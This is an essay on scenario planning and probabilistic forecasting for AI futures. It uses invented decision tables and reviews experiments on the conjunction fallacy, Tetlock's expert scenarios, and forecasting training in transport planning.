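Nearly all the evidence comes from geopolitics, economics and transport, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

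### Three plans for three futures

Suppose a government department has a fixed budget to prepare for AI and considers three futures: AI progress runs away, continues gradually or stalls. The invented scores below show how well each plan would serve the country in each future.

| Plan | Runaway | Gradual | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for runaway progress | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Prepare only for gradual change | 0 | 9 | 4 |
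| Mixed plan | 7 | 7 | 3 |

To compare the plans, an official multiplies each plan's score in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If runaway progress has a 90 per cent chance and the other two futures have 5 per cent each, the runaway plan totals 9.1 and the mixed plan 6.8. If the chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the mixed plan totals 6.2 and the runaway plan 5.6.

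Many changes to a forecast don't change which plan is best. If gradual change stays one and a half times as likely as a stall, the mixed plan is best whenever the chance of runaway progress is between about 19 and 58 per cent. An official who lowers their estimate of that chance from 90 to 70 per cent should therefore keep the runaway plan, but one who lowers it from 65 to 50 per cent should switch to the mixed plan.

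Imagining another future can also improve a plan without changing any probabilities. Suppose the official pictures a stall and so notices that the department is about to buy equipment it could rent. Renting lowers the runaway plan's score from 10 to 9.9 if progress runs away, but raises it to 5 under gradual change and 3 in a stall. With the probabilities still at 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the revised plan scores about 9.3 on average, up from 9.1.

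An official who doesn't trust any of the probabilities could compare regrets instead. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets there. The mixed plan is the safest by this measure because its largest regret is 3, compared with 7 for the runaway plan and 10 for the gradual plan.

But adding a future can easily change which plan the rule selects. Suppose the official adds a fourth, very improbable future in which the runaway plan scores 8 and the other two score nothing. The mixed plan's largest regret rises to 8 while the runaway plan's stays at 7, so the rule now selects the runaway plan. To prevent this, the official has to decide which futures are too unlikely to list, which still requires judging probability.

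### Why a detailed story seems likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. This breaks one of the simplest laws of probability, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each happens.

*Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. Each analyst saw only one of two statements. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its statement described only one of the ways that relations could break down. *Burdensome Details* suggests that the analysts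 should have cut their estimate for the longer statement by a factor of at least four.

The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, whereas the first group had to think of one. Some of the first group may have overlooked Poland, in which case their estimate was too low and the story would have alerted them to a real danger. So a detailed scenario can reveal a route that people had missed and also make it look too likely.

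*AI 2027* might show a reader how AI could quickly automate research, and the reader could reasonably raise their probability of automated research as a result. But the whole story, which includes a theft in February and a whistleblower in October, can't be more likely than automated research alone. Readers can guard against judging it more likely by estimating the probability of automated research after reading the story, then giving the full story a lower figure.

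### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years scoring the predictions of political experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that "foxes", who combine many ideas and criticise their own, were generally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big theory. He also asked experts to work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, using the method scenario consultants recommend.

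According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes for Canada totalled 158 per cent. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, and foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors.

For example, suppose an expert starts with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 20 per cent chance that it breaks up. The exercise then divides the break-up into several detailed routes, perhaps with Quebec leaving first and Alberta turning to the United States. If the expert gives these routes 78 per cent in total and keeps the 80 per cent for staying together, the sum is 158 per cent. Scaling everything back to 100 would make the probabilities consistent, but it would also cut the chance that Canada stays together to about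 51 per cent. Canada did stay together, so the rescaled forecast would be much worse than the original.

Something like this happened when Tetlock pointed out the errors. LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review with the same title as the book, that the hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier estimates, while the foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

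The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the evidence that the totals rose. Econlib reports the loss of accuracy without qualification, but LeCompte calls the evidence for it limited. The exercises covered only two subjects, and the effect was larger for scenarios that involved change. Tetlock's experts already predicted too much change, so imagining more of it made that error worse. The same exercise might improve forecasts in a field where experts have underestimated change, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median AI expert has done so.

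LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's research, hedgehogs who made a wrong forecast changed their views by only 19 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 59 per cent for foxes. This suggests that people committed to one picture of AI's future are likely to dismiss alternatives, even though they probably need them most.

Scenario exercises worked better for correcting experts' memories of their own forecasts. Tetlock's experts later remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and scenario exercises about the conditions at the time moved their recollections partway back towards what they had said. Such exercises could help anyone who has to judge old forecasts of a singularity.

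### Scenarios and confidence

Supporters of scenario planning often say it reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this in 1993 with business students, who estimated figures such as profit margins and gave a range around each estimate. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students widened their ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker's test had no comparison group, however, so the students might have widened their ranges just from reconsidering them.

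Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People are too sure of a single forecast, but they also find detailed stories too believable, so several stories can make them less sure of the forecast. However, the two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size, and the 158 per cent total for Canada shows how large the second can be.

Less encouragingly, Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) found that reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and that reading two conflicting scenarios made them no less confident than reading one. The 186 subjects read one scenario, two or none, then made forecasts covering the next fifty years. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the subjects were psychology undergraduates, and the topics included world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

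The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because Schoemaker measured the width of a range and Kuhn and Sniezek's main result was about a confidence rating. Someone who has read two stories may feel better informed and still give a wide range. The range matters more for choosing a plan, though an official who feels confident may not bother to calculate a range.

Seeing an opposite scenario can also distort people's forecasts, even though it shouldn't change what follows from the original one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people who had also seen an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original, and were more confident in them.

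This could be a problem for paired AI scenarios, where one ends in abundance and the other in a machine takeover. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for debates that focus only on two extremes. If the effect carries over to AI, pairing a frightening scenario with a happy one might make it harder for readers to picture anything in between.

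### Training people to forecast

A much larger experiment found some benefit from scenario training. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned nearly 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then estimated the chances of events such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

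The researchers used Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that gives 90 per cent to the right answer scores 0.02, and one that gives 90 per cent to the wrong answer scores 1.62.

| First-year forecasters working alone | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
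| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, scenario training was better than no training, and probability training was better still. The gains were small, but reasonable for less than an hour of training. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gave the right answer a probability of about 53 per cent would score 0.44, and someone who always gave it about 55 per cent would score 0.41.

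The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, the errors Tetlock's experts had made. So the improvement may have come from careful arithmetic, a wider imagination or both.

Probability training taught people to use reference classes, which means asking how often similar events have happened before. For Berlusconi, a forecaster could look at how long other prime ministers in similar trouble had lasted. There is no comparable record of machines that design their successors. One forecaster might compare them with the industrial revolution and another with technologies that levelled off, and their forecasts would differ widely. The method that did best in the tournament may therefore be less useful for forecasting runaway progress.

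The questions also stayed open for an average of only 102 days. Forecasters could correct their estimates as news arrived, and they soon learned whether they had been right. People forecasting AI in 2040 can't practice this way because they have to wait years for the outcome.

### Roads, ports and flexible plans

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell, which used it before the 1973 oil crisis and coped well with the sudden rise in prices. By 1981, 38 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used the method. Shell's success is poor evidence that the method works, because few people would have heard of a company that wrote scenarios and was still taken by surprise. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

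MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls the evidence on how the method affects executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". Phadnis and colleagues sought better evidence in three workshops at American transport agencies, where experts from business and government assessed real investments in highways, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. Each expert gave an opinion before the workshop, then spent part of the day discussing one scenario with a small group. All the groups then met to compare the scenarios.

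At an ocean port, nearly 70 per cent of the experts' individual judgements had changed after the workshop, although their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Some experts had become more confident, some had become less confident, and some had changed their recommendation.

After discussing a single scenario, experts tended to turn in favour of investments that suited it and against those that didn't. Among the judgements that changed, 63 per cent became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47 per cent overall. This is rather worrying because the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario a group received was no evidence of which future was coming. Unless the experts misunderstood the question and judged the investments only for their assigned scenario,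 the discussion itself had changed their views. A department that shows its staff only a take-off scenario should expect a similar effect.

Experts were less likely to change judgements they had been certain of. They changed 37 per cent of these, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. This is helpful if they were right to be certain, but if they had merely taken a default future for granted, the workshop had the least effect on the people who most needed it.

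In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways to invest, from committing to specific projects to setting aside a general fund. They chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent of the time afterwards. The second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent of choices.

This is like moving from a plan for one future to a mixed plan, which isn't necessarily an improvement. In the department's example, an official who correctly gives runaway progress 90 per cent would lose 2.3 points by switching. It takes decades to learn whether a road or port was worth building, and the researchers didn't try to measure whether the new choices were better. They also had no comparison group. Their questionnaire included a description of how flexible each option was, and after a day of talk about uncertainty, some experts may have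 guessed which answer the organisers wanted.

Phadnis and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, in which scenarios made students less easily swayed by how a choice was worded, a real improvement in reasoning. The students also rated their decisions as better, but this is much weaker evidence because people can feel good about a bad decision.

### Methods for imagining AI

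Avin compares nine kinds of tool for exploring the future of AI, from novels to surveys and role-play, and finds that none is best at everything. Fiction is imaginative and plentiful, but it has to entertain. It also favours robots over less visible systems such as software networks, because a body is easier to film. Expert surveys give a snapshot of opinion without the reasons behind it. Extending past trends starts from solid data, but feedback, which is central to the argument about runaway progress, can break a trend.

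He prefers role-play that draws on data and expert knowledge, with people taking the parts of companies, governments and others. This could reveal reactions that a written scenario easily misses. In the department's example, a player representing a rival country might respond to the runaway plan by speeding up that country's own programme. The official would then have to lower the plan's scores, even though the initial probabilities were right.

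Avin has an interest in this conclusion, because his chapter led to a role-play called Intelligence Rising. His comparison also rests on informed judgement, since he doesn't measure whether any of the nine tools improved anyone's forecasts or choices. He still gives a useful warning that people who all use the same tool can produce many more futures without much more variety.

Raford's later research on online foresight has a similar limitation. He reported, as he had in his 2011 deck, that online platforms can bring in more people from more varied backgrounds and collect their ideas faster. More participants may well think of futures a small team would miss, but the number of ideas doesn't show whether anyone judges them well.

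Testing AI scenarios directly would not be hard. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read no scenario, one story about runaway progress, or a balanced set of scenarios, then ask them for probabilities on questions that will be settled within two years. They could also ask the officials to choose between plans with known costs. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments come fairly close, but they measured worry rather than how likely people thought an event was or what they would do about it.

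Such a test should also ask people to retell the scenario some months later. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anticipating futures* that stories about the future change as people pass them on, and that nobody fully controls the result. They draw this general point from many disciplines, but AI scenarios seem especially likely to change in this way, as when readers mistook the title of *AI 2027* for a deadline.

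### When to concentrate on one future

Futurists usually recommend considering many different futures, and *The current state of scenario development* (2007) treats this as a principle of their field. The advice is sound when modest preparation prevents a large loss, but each added future leaves less time for the others. A team with forty days for planning can spend ten days on each of four futures but only two on each of twenty, and two days may be too few to find out whether a plan would work.

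Scenario planners can also draw too strong a conclusion from uncertainty. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) used the early months of Covid-19 as an example. The virus might come under control quickly, or it might last for years and undo much of globalisation. Both were plausible, but no president or chief executive could prepare fully for every such possibility.

People who concentrate on runaway AI often do so because the stakes are so high, which is a better reason than certainty that it will happen. Suppose the scores in the runaway column of the department's table are multiplied by ten, so that the three plans score 100, 0 and 70 if progress runs away. If gradual change is still one and a half times as likely as a stall, the runaway plan is now best whenever the chance of runaway progress is above about 12 per cent. An official could think runaway progress quite unlikely and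 still be right to spend the whole budget preparing for it.

This argument depends on how much the last part of the budget achieves. If the mixed plan scored 95 in the runaway future instead of 70, the threshold would rise from 12 to about 46 per cent, even with the same stakes. The five-hundredth specialist who can inspect a laboratory's security may add very little, even if the first few matter enormously. High stakes justify giving a future serious attention, but they justify giving it all the attention only if extra effort keeps improving the outcome.

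Concentrating effort also requires knowing what would help. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, preparing for life after a singularity would be guesswork, but people could still prepare for the period leading up to it, for example by securing laboratories or agreeing on when to stop a training run.

One organisation can narrow its focus more safely if others cover what it leaves out. A laboratory's security team can reasonably spend all its time on runaway progress while a labour ministry studies gradual change. But a country whose ministries all planned for the same future would be badly exposed, even if each ministry had good reasons for its choice.

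### Watching for signs

Some researchers want to combine scenarios with forecasts, so that planners can start broadly and narrow down later. Axios reports that Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, propose writing clusters of questions for each scenario, the answers to which should give early signs of which future is arriving. *Integrated strategic forecasting* describes a similar proposal by the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which policymakers use scenarios to rehearse difficult choices and a crowd of forecasters estimates what is likely.

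This might help the department. Suppose the official, using the original table and probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, decides to watch for a clear fall in the doubling time of AI's abilities over the next year. Such a fall has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if progress is going to run away, 10 per cent if change is going to be gradual and 2 per cent if progress is going to stall.

If the sign appears, the probability of runaway progress rises from 50 to about 90 per cent, and the official should choose the runaway plan. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 30 per cent, and the mixed plan is best. If waiting loses no points, an official who waits to see whether the sign appears can expect about 6.9 points, compared with 6.2 for choosing the mixed plan at once.

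Waiting makes the runaway plan less effective, however, because a runaway process grows most near the end. If a year's delay cut that plan's score in a runaway future from 10 to below about 7.5, the department would do at least as well by starting the mixed plan now as by waiting for the sign.
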